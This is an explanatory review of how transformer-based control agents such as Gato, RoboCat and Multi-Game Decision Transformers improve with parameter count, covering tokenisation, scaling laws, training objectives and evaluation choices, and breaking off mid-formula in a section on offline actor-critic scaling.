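# How the performance of transformer agents on control tasks changes with parameter count

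## What does it mean for a control agent to improve with size?

A transformer agent is a neural network that takes in a record of what it has observed and done, and outputs the next action, such as a button press in a game or a movement of a robot arm. The transformer is the network design behind modern language models, and these agents also treat their task as continuing a sequence, with actions in place of words. Language models have improved in a fairly regular way as developers made them larger, which raises the question of whether agents that act in games, simulators or the physical world do the same. The evidence ranges from DeepMind's Gato in 2022, whose smallest version had 79 million learned weights, to a November 2026 robot controller that draws on a model with 552 billion.

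Whether a control agent improves with size depends on the test, the score and what else the experimenters held constant, so a larger agent can improve in one sense but not in another.

### From camera image to motor command

A transformer operates on tokens, small units that it turns into vectors of numbers. Text splits easily into word fragments, but images and joint angles have no such natural pieces, so the designer has to choose a conversion. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe a very direct one for Gato, which uses the same weights to play Atari games, move simulated bodies and stack blocks with a real arm. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered row by row. Button presses are already whole numbers and need little work. For a continuous reading such as a joint angle, they use a logarithmic scale from −1 to 1 that keeps more detail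 near zero, then divide it into 1,024 equal bins. The token is the bin number plus 32,000, because the lower numbers are used for text. Each moment of an episode becomes a series of observation tokens, a separator and a series of action tokens, with the moments arranged in time order.

At each control step, the block-stacking robot's two cameras each deliver an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image is divided into 64 squares, with one token per square, so the network receives 128 image tokens plus a few for the joints and the gripper. The network assigns a probability to every possible value of the next action token, and the program samples from those probabilities. This robot needs five action tokens, four for velocities and one for the gripper. If a velocity token comes out as 32,768, the program subtracts 32,000, looks up bin 768 and sends the arm a command of about 0.5 on a scale from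 −1 to 1. This cycle repeats every twentieth of a second, or 400 times in a 20-second episode.

Gato's window of 1,024 tokens would hold about seven such steps, or a third of a second of memory. On the real robot, Reed and colleagues kept only the current step and produced all five action tokens at once, because the network had to run fast enough to control a physical arm in real time.

Newer robot controllers often don't use bins. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies built on a model that has already learned from images and text. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the large pretrained part, or backbone, processes the current camera images and the instruction once. A smaller network then starts from random noise and refines it in four steps into a chunk of future commands, expressed as continuous numbers. On one simulated benchmark, the chunk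 covers 16 timesteps, and the robot executes eight of them before the backbone runs again.

### What counts as size

A parameter is a number in the network that training adjusts. The parameter count is the usual measure of size, and for a standard transformer it depends almost entirely on the number of layers and the width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the count as roughly 12 × layers × width². This estimate excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without it. Gato's largest version has 24 layers of width 2,048, so the formula gives 1.21 billion parameters, compared with the 1.18 billion that Reed and colleagues report.

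Parameter counts are harder to interpret for newer models. A mixture of experts is a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which run for any given token, so its total parameter count overstates how much computation it does. ScaleVLA's backbone is a mixture of experts. Yu and colleagues also run only its 20-layer encoder, not its 20-layer decoder, so "552 billion" is the size of the model they started from, not of the part that controls the robot. For models that differ this much in operations per parameter, *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) suggests counting the arithmetic operations in one pass through the network instead, which seems the better measure here.

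### Two ways to learn from recordings

The two dominant training methods start from recorded episodes and produce a policy. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and a policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what the agent has observed.

Behaviour cloning trains a network to imitate a demonstrator. The network processes a recording up to some moment and predicts the demonstrator's next action, and training adjusts the weights to make that action more probable. Gato's loss, which training reduces, is the sum of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each recorded text or action token. An action token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 90% adds 0.11. The loss does not include reward, the number that scores how well the task is going, so a cloned policy will copy a clumsy demonstrator faithfully. To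 address this, Reed and colleagues kept only episodes whose total reward, or return, was at least 80% of the expert's. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part comes from the gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy, and no amount of data removes it. Small errors can also compound over a long episode.

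Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but it aims for the highest expected return instead of the closest copy. The agent never acts during training, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it keeps trying actions and learns from the results (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Many methods train the network to estimate the reward still to come after each possible action, and the policy favours actions with high estimates. This allows "stitching". If one recording shows a good approach to a door but a botched turn of the handle, and another shows a bad approach but a clean turn, the method can in principle combine the good approach with the clean turn. Its weakness is that the network may overrate actions that no recording contains, and the agent cannot correct the mistake by trying them. Some methods therefore subtract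 a penalty from the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning can beat behaviour cloning when the data are noisy or the reward is sparse, especially on long tasks. Their analysis gives it no advantage when the expert recordings are perfect and the task has no helpful structure.

Some agents fall between the two. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) surveys a family that began with the Decision Transformer, in which the desired return is part of the sequence. These agents are still trained by imitation, but at test time the operator can enter a high return to elicit the behaviour that went with high returns in the data.

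### Where the training distribution ends

An agent's score depends heavily on how much the test differs from the training data. Ranking test conditions by this difference makes it easier to describe. The example assumes that the demonstrations showed a robot putting a carrot on a plate.

| What is new at test time | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The carrot lies a little further left | In-distribution, if the demonstrations covered that range of positions |
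| Objects | A courgette replaces the carrot | Out-of-distribution |
| Scene | The same job on a higher counter in another kitchen | Out-of-distribution |
| Task | Turn the carrot around instead of moving it | Out-of-distribution |
| Domain | An Atari game instead of a kitchen | Out-of-distribution |

In-distribution tests use new episodes, but their tasks and conditions are of the kind found in the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests include tasks or conditions of a kind not found there. How much a new setting differs from the training data also depends on how broad that data is. One more kitchen may be a very small change for an agent whose demonstrations already include hundreds of kitchens.

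Papers differ on which tests count as out of distribution. Reed and colleagues counted stacking familiar block shapes as in-distribution, even when the starting conditions were new. They called stacking unseen shapes "skill generalization" and reserved "out of distribution" for new tasks. Yu and colleagues used "out of distribution" for familiar kinds of kitchen task in new kitchens. Kumar and colleagues treated even a change in starting positions between data collection and testing as a small distribution shift.

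*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its starting situations, its instruction and its test for success, and defines generalisation as performance after a change to a base task. The change can affect what the camera shows, what the instruction says, what movement the task requires, or several of these together. The paper lists 22 kinds of change, and its survey of earlier work shows that evaluations covered them unevenly, so two papers can both report "generalisation" but have measured different things. For example, the evaluation of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, included reworded instructions but no clutter or altered surface heights, while the evaluation of π0, another VLA, included clutter and altered surface heights but no reworded instructions.

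The choice of test conditions can affect results more than any other factor. Yu and colleagues' largest policy succeeded in 96.1% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The same policies averaged 45.1% when the objects or surroundings changed and the policies were not retrained.

It also matters whether the agent gets any training on the new condition. Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from Gato's training data, then fine-tuned the agent on a limited number of demonstrations of each before testing it. This measures how fast the agent adapts. A zero-shot test, without fine-tuning, measures what already transfers from earlier training, and size could help with one more than the other.

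### Scores, losses and power laws

Robot papers mostly report a success rate, the share of trials that end with the job done. Games have points on incompatible scales, so averaging across them requires a common unit. The expert-normalised score sets a random policy at 0% and the expert that produced the training data at 100%:

score = 100 × (agent − random) / (expert − random)

Suppose random play earns 20 points in some game and the expert earns 220. An agent with 170 points scores (170 − 20) / (220 − 20) = 75%. An agent with 240 points scores 110%, and one with 10 points scores −5%. The expert is often another program, so 100% need not mean human skill. In seven of the 51 Atari games that Reed and colleagues used, the experts scored below the average human. Reed and colleagues' headline average weights domains equally, so Sokoban, a single box-pushing puzzle, counts as much as a navigation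 suite with 254 tasks.

Scaling laws usually describe the loss instead of the score. The common form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives in nearly the same notation, is

L(N) = L0 + a·N^(−b)

N is the parameter count and L(N) is the loss on data kept out of training. L0 is the floor, the loss that remains however large the network gets. In control, part of the floor comes from differences between demonstrators. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, no network can predict which way the next one will go. The constant a sets the scale of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent b sets how quickly that part shrinks as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues measured b at about 0.076 for language models, in a fit without a floor. At that rate, ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16%, and halving it takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters. Once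 L0 is subtracted, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line is fitted to one range of sizes in one set-up, and the slope can differ in another regime, so extending the line may give wrong predictions.

A success rate cannot follow a power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%. If it rises from 40% to 60% when the parameter count grows tenfold, a power law would multiply it by 1.5 again at each further tenfold increase, giving 90% and then an impossible 135%. Expert-normalised scores can pass 100%, but an agent trained to imitate an expert is unlikely to score far above that expert, so in practice these scores flatten too.

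The ratio of failures to successes avoids this problem. Hilton and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law in CoinRun, a game in which the agent either reaches the coin or does not. If that ratio fell fourfold with each tenfold increase in size, an agent that started at 50% success would go to 80%, 94% and 98.5%. The gains would shrink from 30 points to 14 to about 4, even though the ratio kept falling at the same rate. A flattening success curve is therefore weak evidence that size has stopped helping.

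Scores without a ceiling can cause a different problem. Hilton and colleagues note that in the shooting game StarPilot, averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more, so average points jump because of the game's design. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by rating agents against one another, as chess players are rated, according to which of two agents earned more on the same levels. The rating rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and it extrapolated well where average points did not.

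### Equal data, equal compute or convergence

A large and a small model can be compared under different conditions, and the conditions affect which one performs better. A rule of thumb for estimating training compute is that a transformer needs about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues derive this by counting the operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

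At equal data, both models process the same tokens. Reed and colleagues compared Gato's three sizes this way. Their full training schedule is about 524 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.7 × 10²¹ operations for the largest version and 2.5 × 10²⁰ for the smallest, a 15-fold difference in compute. Comparing at equal data is reasonable where data are the scarce resource, as with robot demonstrations, but for VLAs "equal data" covers only the robot data. Yu and colleagues gave every backbone the same demonstrations, but the backbones came from different developers and had different pretraining.

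At equal compute, a smaller model trains on more tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and found that loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Their 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used about the same compute but trained on 300 billion tokens. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to game-playing agents. Their networks were convolutional, a design for images to which the 6ND rule does not apply, so they counted operations per video frame directly.

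Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that ties the two bases together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training data. If D is fixed, the last term is a constant and merges with E into the floor L0. So when agents of growing size level off on a fixed dataset, the cause may be too few demonstrations, in which case the plateau is little evidence of what larger networks could do with more.

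Comparison at convergence means training each model until its loss stops falling, with enough data to keep it from simply memorising the examples. Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameter count N alone describes this case. This comparison comes closest to isolating what a network of a given size can represent, but it uses compute inefficiently, since they found that a larger model stopped well before convergence reaches a lower loss for the same compute.

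## How much did Gato improve as it grew from 79 million to 1.18 billion parameters?

Reed and colleagues (2022) trained Gato at three sizes, using the same data and number of tokens for each. The larger versions scored higher on the tasks they had trained on, with each step up in size raising the average score by roughly a fifth. Much of the later debate about scaling control agents goes back to this comparison.

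### The data and the three networks

Most of Gato's training data came from other agents. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded episodes from reinforcement-learning agents at or near the best then available, while those agents were still learning. Many early episodes were poor, so they kept only those with at least 80% of the expert's return. They defined the expert's return as its best average over many consecutive episodes, so that a single lucky episode could not determine it.

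The paper's table of datasets lists 596 control tasks with about 1.5 trillion tokens, including Atari games, navigation in 3D mazes, simulated walking bodies and the block-stacking arm. The body of the paper gives 604 tasks. The extra eight are probably the text and image datasets Gato was also trained on, although the paper also uses 604 as the total number of control tasks when reporting how many Gato did well on.

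Control data made up about 85% of each training batch, and text and images the rest. Each domain's share was not proportional to the amount of data available. The recordings of the 51 standard Atari games come to 1.26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the control data, but Reed and colleagues gave them 9.5% of every batch. Over the full training run, each version of Gato therefore processed about 50 billion Atari tokens, equivalent to 40 passes through the recordings. The largest dataset, 791 billion tokens from randomised simulated bodies, made up about 3% of each batch, so training covered a fiftieth of it.

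Because Gato uses the same weights for every task, it has to identify the current one. Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task as a prompt. At test time, they also prompted the network with part of a successful demonstration.

The three networks differ in depth as well as width:

| Version | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Parameters relative to the smallest |
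|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 8 | 768 | 24 | 1 |
| 364 million | 12 | 1,536 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 1.18 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 14.9 |

An attention head is a part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. The middle version has half as many heads as the smallest, but each is four times as wide. Increasing "size" here therefore means changing several things at once, which is normal in scaling studies but makes it hard to say which change helped.

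### What the curves show

Reed and colleagues averaged the expert-normalised scores over the tasks in each domain, then averaged those results across domains. The figure plots this overall average for each network against the number of tokens processed during training.

With about 15 equally weighted domains, a gain of 30 points in Sokoban raises the overall score by 2 points, while the same gain on one of the 254 navigation tasks raises it by less than a hundredth of a point. An agent's overall score could therefore rise substantially if it improved greatly in a few domains with few tasks but didn't improve on most individual tasks. The figure has no breakdown by domain, so readers can't check whether this happened.

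Gato's average score rose by about 20% in relative terms when it grew from 79 million to 364 million parameters, and by about 20% again when it grew to 1.18 billion. If the smallest network had averaged 50% of expert performance, the others would have been near 60% and 72%. These gains are approximate because they are read from the paper's curves, and it gives no table of final scores. Reed and colleagues say only that there is "a significant performance improvement with increased scale" for an equal number of tokens. They call the section a scaling-law analysis but fit no formula to the points.

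The first step multiplied the parameters by 4.6 and the second by 3.2, so similar gains from both would mean that returns to size had not yet started to shrink. The plot probably can't support that conclusion, since misreading it by a few points would reverse the result. It is much more certain that the bigger network did better at both steps on in-distribution tasks with the same data.

### The same comparison at equal compute

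Equal tokens is a generous basis for the large network, which used about 15 times the compute of the smallest. The shared schedule was one million training steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. To spend as much compute as the largest network, the 79-million-parameter one would have to process

5.2 × 10¹¹ × (1,180 / 79) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹² tokens,

or 7.8 trillion. The middle network would need 1.7 trillion. Reed and colleagues trained neither for that long, so the experiment does not establish that a larger network is the best use of a fixed compute budget.

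The gap may be even wider. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which estimates parameter count from the number of layers and their width, gives only 57 million for the smallest network. By that count, the largest network used about 21 times as much compute as the smallest.

Training the smallest Gato for fifteen times as long would probably not have let it catch up with the largest, according to a rough estimate from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models. The formula adds one term to the loss for finite size and another for finite data. With their constants, the size term is about 0.84 for the smallest Gato and 0.33 for the largest. The data term is 0.21 at 0.52 trillion tokens and would fall to 0.10 at 7.8 trillion. The smallest network's total would therefore drop from 1.05 to 0.94, closing less than a quarter of its gap with the largest, whose total is 0.55 without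 any extra training. The gain is small because the smallest network had already trained on some 6,600 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

This estimate borrows constants from text, and Gato's loss counts only text and action tokens. In an Atari game, each moment takes 20 image tokens, a separator and one action, so the network learns to predict only one token in 22. If only a twentieth of all tokens count as data, the longer training would close about half of the gap under the same formula. However, the formula assumes fresh data, and at 7.8 trillion tokens the small network would go through the Atari recordings nearly 600 times. These estimates can't replace a measurement, but they suggest that the largest Gato would also have performed better at equal compute, by a smaller margin.

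The existing training runs also allow a comparison at equal compute, but it would be biased against the largest network. After about 35 billion tokens, 7% of the way through its schedule, that network had used as much compute as the smallest one used in its entire training, so a reader could compare its score at that point with the smallest network's final score. But Reed and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the full million steps, and at 7% it was still close to its peak. Hoffmann and colleagues found that unfinished runs like this look worse than runs planned to stop at that length.

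### Did the generalist run out of capacity?

Reed and colleagues also compared networks of the same size trained on different numbers of tasks. The 1.18-billion-parameter generalist reached the level of an average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on the 51 Atari games beat the average human on 44. The other seven were the games where the experts that supplied the training data played below human level, so the specialist did about as well as its data allowed.

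"A Generalist Agent" also reports training the smallest architecture only on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The resulting agent succeeded in 96.6% of trials on average, with less information about the simulator's state than the generalist had. So 79 million parameters are enough for these 50 tasks if the network has nothing else to learn.

The usual explanation for such gaps is interference. Training adjusts shared weights to suit every task at once, and a change that helps one task can hurt another. For example, if two tasks share a single weight w and have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², each reaches a loss of zero when trained alone, the first at w = 1 and the second at w = −1. When they are trained together, the best compromise is w = 0, where both have a loss of 1. A second weight removes the conflict if the input identifies the task,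 because each task can then use its own weight. A larger network has more capacity for separate solutions, so it should have less interference.

Reed and colleagues wrote that the Atari result "suggests that scaling Gato may result in even better performance." *Gato's Generalisation* (Sourbut, 2022) lists that sentence among examples of motivated reasoning in the Gato paper. The criticism has some merit, because a specialist beating a generalist of equal size is also a reason to train specialists, and the result alone does not show that a larger generalist would close the gap.

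The Atari comparison also changes more than the number of tasks. The generalist drew 9.5% of its batches from the 51 Atari games, while the specialist drew all of its batches from them. If both trained for the same number of steps, the specialist saw about ten times as much Atari data. Its higher score could come from the extra data, from the absence of interference between tasks, or from both, and only interference depends on model capacity. The Meta-World result has no matching generalist score, because the smallest Gato's performance on those tasks is reported only as part of the overall average.

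Another difficulty, raised in Sourbut's essay, is that DeepMind's earlier DQN agents learned Atari games with little more than a million parameters each, using one network per game. Fifty-one such networks would have well under a tenth as many parameters as the largest Gato, so by this crude count Gato had more than enough for every game. But the DQN networks used a design made for images, read only the last four frames, and learned by playing. A transformer that learns from recordings may need many more parameters for the same skill, so the count does not rule out that Gato had too few.

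Sourbut also guesses that tokens from different domains look different enough for Gato's early layers to detect the domain, and that later layers could then handle each domain more or less separately. If so, a larger Gato would improve mainly because each domain gets more parameters, and learning in one domain would help little in another. Nobody had tested this when the essay appeared. Sourbut suggests several tests, such as checking how early in the network a simple classifier can identify the task.

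Training on many tasks did not always reduce performance. In real block-stacking with familiar shapes, an early version of Gato averaged 75.6% success, compared with 74.6% for a specialist trained by filtered behaviour cloning. Any loss from interference between tasks was therefore either small or offset by other gains.

A cleaner test would train generalists and Atari specialists at all three sizes, with the same number of Atari tokens for each. If the specialists' lead shrank as the networks grew, limited capacity would be the likely cause of that lead; if it stayed the same, the likely cause would be something else in the training mix. Reed and colleagues trained specialists at only one size per domain, so a capacity limit is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their results.

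### How much three points can support

A power law with a floor has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall at a slowing rate. A good fit to Gato's three sizes would therefore be no evidence that the law holds. Testing it would take at least a fourth size. The sizes also cover a short range, a factor of 15.

The experts' performance also limits Gato's score, though not strictly. An expert occasionally makes random mistakes, and a network that learns the expert's usual action can avoid some of them. The filter also removes the expert's worst episodes from the training data. Gato matched or exceeded its experts on nearly 200 tasks, but this is a smaller achievement than finding strategies that no expert used.

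Those who found the trend informative could answer many of these objections. They pointed out that the curves look like those of language and vision models, where the trend continued for many more orders of magnitude. Reed and colleagues had stopped at 1.18 billion parameters so that the network could control a robot in real time, not because larger versions had failed. Early language models also lost to specialised systems before larger ones overtook them, so Gato's loss to an Atari specialist in 2022 is not necessarily strong evidence that larger versions would lose too.

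Earlier attempts to train one network on many Atari games ran into severe interference and needed special techniques to work at all. Gato learned hundreds of very different tasks with an ordinary transformer and an ordinary loss, and adding parameters improved its performance. This is good evidence that larger models still do better when tasks are mixed. It is much weaker evidence about how far the improvement continues, because testing whether Gato scales like a language model would have required a fourth and fifth model size.

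### RoboCat's two sizes

DeepMind returned to the question a year later, on a smaller scale. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot agent that is built on Gato's architecture but handles only manipulation tasks, with each goal given as an image of the finished task. The paper compares versions with 1.18 billion and 364 million parameters on simulated stacking, tower-building and pyramid-building, all in-distribution. The larger version's success rate was 6–21% higher, with a small difference for stacking and much larger ones for towers and pyramids.

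Gato's single average did not show this breakdown, which fits the idea that hard tasks need more capacity. But part of the pattern may come from the ceiling on success rates, since an agent that already stacks blocks in 80% of trials can improve by at most 20 percentage points.

Bousmalis and colleagues also compared both versions with single-task agents built on pretrained vision networks, the best of which had 197 million and 438 million parameters. The small generalist was competitive with these specialists on pyramids but did worse on towers, while the large one beat them on both. Bousmalis and colleagues conclude that a generalist needs "sufficient capacity" for the harder simulated tasks. This comes closer to the missing test than anything in the Gato paper, because the larger generalist overtook specialists that the smaller one did not. It still doesn't cleanly measure interference,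 because the specialists had a different design and different pretraining.

A further experiment seems to show that training on some tasks improves performance on others. Of two versions with 1.18 billion parameters, the one trained on all 240 tasks outperformed the one trained on a subset, even on the subset's own tasks. Sharing weights may well help with robot manipulation tasks but hurt with Atari and image captioning, which have far less in common.

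Differences in learning rate complicate both RoboCat comparisons. The large model trained on the subset had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the 10⁻⁴ used for the 364-million-parameter model and the full RoboCat. It is the larger model in the size comparison and the weaker one in the task-set comparison, so the learning rate may explain some of the difference in each. The paper has no run that isolates this effect. RoboCat improved with size, as Gato did, on a narrower set of tasks, but two sizes can't show the shape of the curve.

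## Does the training objective decide whether size helps?

Gato and RoboCat both learned by imitation, so their gains with size don't show whether agents that learn from reward also improve as they grow. Such agents can improve, provided that the loss and the network design keep training stable. Results from 2022 suggested they might not, because on a large set of Atari games, transformers trained to predict recorded play improved with size while networks trained to estimate future reward did not. Later experiments overturned much of this result. Some imitation agents have also stopped improving at quite small sizes.

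### Choosing a return, then an action

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters, each on all 41 Atari games in their training set. The training data were recordings of game-playing agents at every stage of those agents' own training, and amount to 4.1 billion game steps, or almost 160 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues kept every episode, whereas Gato's developers had removed weak ones from their data. An agent that copied all this play faithfully would be mediocre, so the network also has to learn which play was good.

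It does this by return conditioning. Each step in the sequence consists of 36 image tokens followed by the return still to come, the action and the reward. During training the return is known, because the episode is already over, and the network learns to predict it along with the action and the reward. At test time, Lee and colleagues' network proposes its own target return at every step, where an ordinary Decision Transformer relies on the operator. It assigns a probability P(R) to each whole-number return R from −20 to 100, and the program then tilts these probabilities towards high returns:

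log P′(R) = log P(R) + 10 × (R + 20) / 120, up to a constant

The program draws a return from the tilted distribution, and the network chooses an action to go with it.

Suppose the network assigns a 50% chance to a return of 20, 5% to a return of 80 and one in a million to a return of 100. The tilt multiplies the odds of 80 against 20 by e⁵, or about 148, which makes 80 roughly 15 times as likely as 20. A return of 100 is still about 9,000 times less likely than 80. The agent therefore favors high returns, but only those that are plausible under the network's predictions from the current position.

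Training still consists entirely of predicting recorded data, so *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning, classifies this agent and Gato as imitation learners.

### Gains on 41 games and on five new ones

The 200-million-parameter version reached 126% of human level with one set of weights for all the games. On this scale, 100% is a human player's score, not the expert's, and the average covers only the middle half of the games so that a few extreme results can't dominate. The recordings averaged 101%, so the agent played better than its training data, but agents trained on one game each did better.

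Scores on the training games rose with each increase in model size. When Lee and colleagues trained the same transformer by behaviour cloning, without the return tokens, it did worse on 31 of the 41 games. Scores for the alternatives they tested, including behaviour cloning, either levelled off with size or improved much more slowly.

Lee and colleagues trained each size only once, because the largest took eight days on 64 of Google's AI chips, but they repeated the 40-million-parameter run with four more random seeds as a check. Those five runs averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the largest version varies about as much, its 31-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. They also tuned the training settings on the 40-million-parameter version and reused them for the largest, which would, if anything, put the largest at a disadvantage.

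Lee and colleagues kept five games out of training: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. These are out-of-distribution tasks, but the test was not zero-shot because they first fine-tuned the agent on 1% of the recordings for each game. Larger versions of the agent scored higher after fine-tuning.

The main comparison was conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that penalises unfamiliar actions. Increasing this agent's size from about 5 million to 120 million parameters did not improve it on the training games, and the larger versions did much worse on the held-out games. Lee and colleagues attributed this to unstable value learning, which they thought worsened in larger networks.

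However, their Q-learning agents used Impala, a convolutional network common in game-playing research, so the comparison changed the architecture as well as the objective. As a partial control, they also trained Impala networks with return conditioning. These networks beat Q-learning at every size tested but did worse than the transformer, which suggests that both the objective and the architecture mattered.

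### Why value estimates can go wrong in large networks

Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. A recording supplies the next reward r and the next situation s′, and the network's own estimate has to stand in for everything after that:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1, such as 0.99. Training moves Q(s, a) towards this target. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. Behaviour cloning doesn't bootstrap, because its target is the recorded action, which stays the same whatever the network predicts.

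The loop can amplify errors. Atari has 18 possible actions. Suppose all 18 are always worth exactly 10, and the network's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 18 estimates will then be about 1.8 too high on average. Training copies this excess into the estimate for the previous situation, and the next round adds more. If the random errors stayed the same size, the excess would keep growing until it leveled off at about 180, even though every action is worth only 10.

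Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, a neural network and data from a different policy the "deadly triad". Hu and colleagues list it among the weaknesses that remain when a transformer replaces an older network in standard reinforcement learning.

More parameters can reduce performance, because a larger network can fit its targets more closely, including the errors in them. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformer value networks with 0.4 million to 26 million parameters on five simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. Average success fell from 46% to 6% as the networks grew. The smallest network's value estimates changed smoothly, while the largest network's had abrupt jumps.

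Dong and colleagues traced the problem to the attention heads, which in larger networks concentrated on a handful of tokens. They measured this by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attention each token receives. Entropy is 3.7 when attention is spread evenly over 40 tokens and zero when it all falls on one. As a remedy, they added a loss term that steers the entropy in each layer towards a chosen value.

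With the remedy, success across 25 tasks improved by 43% from the smallest network to the largest. This must be a relative gain, probably from about 28% to 40%, because the method's average success was only 40%. Removing only the entropy term greatly reduced the 26-million-parameter network's performance, which is good evidence that the collapse is part of the cause and not just a symptom. But even that network has only a third as many parameters as the smallest Gato, and each agent learned a single task.

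Another option is to train the network on the total reward each recorded episode earned, instead of bootstrapping. Dong and colleagues note that bootstrapping has generally worked better, though it is less stable.

### The same Atari games with a different network and loss

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) replied to Lee and colleagues within months. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* kept conservative Q-learning and used 40 of the 41 games, but made three changes.

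- They replaced Impala with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from computer vision, which they adapted to keep track of where things are on the screen.
- They changed the loss. Instead of one number per action, the network outputs probabilities for 51 possible values between −20 and 20, and trains with cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use to predict words.
- They rescaled the features just before the output layer to a fixed length.

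The new loss may help because squared error gives more weight to games with large values. A 10% error on a value of 20 adds 100 times as much to the squared error as a 10% error on a value of 2. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues had already rescaled rewards to reduce this imbalance, and cross-entropy still did much better, so they were unsure why it helped. The fixed range also caps estimates at 20, which stops them from growing without limit as they did in the example above.

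Scores now rose with size. On the 40 games, moving from ResNet 50 to the larger ResNet 101 raised the median score from 41% to 60% of human level with squared error, and from 54% to 99% with cross-entropy. In a smaller test on six games, normalising the features improved scores at all three sizes, but larger networks did better with or without it. Cross-entropy and normalisation both raised scores, and cross-entropy increased the gain from size, but neither was necessary for larger networks to do better.

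The remaining explanation is the architecture. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Impala largely caused the poor scaling, because return-conditioned agents that used it in Lee and colleagues' control experiment also got worse with size. This seems right for the Atari result, but the collapse in Dong and colleagues' transformers shows that value learning can also fail as models grow in an architecture that works well for imitation.

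The difference between the two objectives depended strongly on the data. When Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues used only the first fifth of the recordings, where play averaged 51% of human level, their 80-million-parameter Q-learning agent reached 77.8% and the 200-million-parameter Multi-Game Decision Transformer reached 30.6%. With the full recordings, the scores were 114.1% and 111.8%. Each of these results comes from one training run. The 2-point difference on the full recordings is well within the variation that Lee and colleagues found between seeds, but the 47-point difference on the weaker data is not. Q-learning probably did better on the weaker data because it can combine parts of different episodes, while return conditioning depends more on having whole episodes that went well.

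Penalizing unfamiliar actions remained essential. Without the penalty, the score on 40 games fell from 114.1% to 13.5%. In a six-game test with a smaller network, the score fell only from 223% to 188%, so the penalty may matter more as the number of tasks grows.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues also fine-tuned their agent on the five held-out games, where it beat the alternatives by 82% on average. Value learning can therefore produce an agent that adapts well to new games, but because they fine-tuned only one size of agent, the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one adapts better.

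### One transformer, two objectives

ResNets are not transformers, so a fairer test would train the same transformer with both objectives on the same data. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2024) did this at five sizes: 32, 73, 164, 391 and 988 million parameters. The data covered 132 continuous-control tasks, 30 of them on real robots. Some tasks used simulated bodies from Gato's training set, and others were stacking tasks from RoboCat's.

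Their agent, the Perceiver-Actor-Critic or PAC, first condenses 2,634 input tokens per timestep into 32 vectors, so that even the largest version can control a robot 20 times a second. It has two outputs. The actor gives probabilities for actions, and the critic estimates their value, again as a distribution over bins. The training loss is

α × imitation + (1 − α) × improvement + β × critic error

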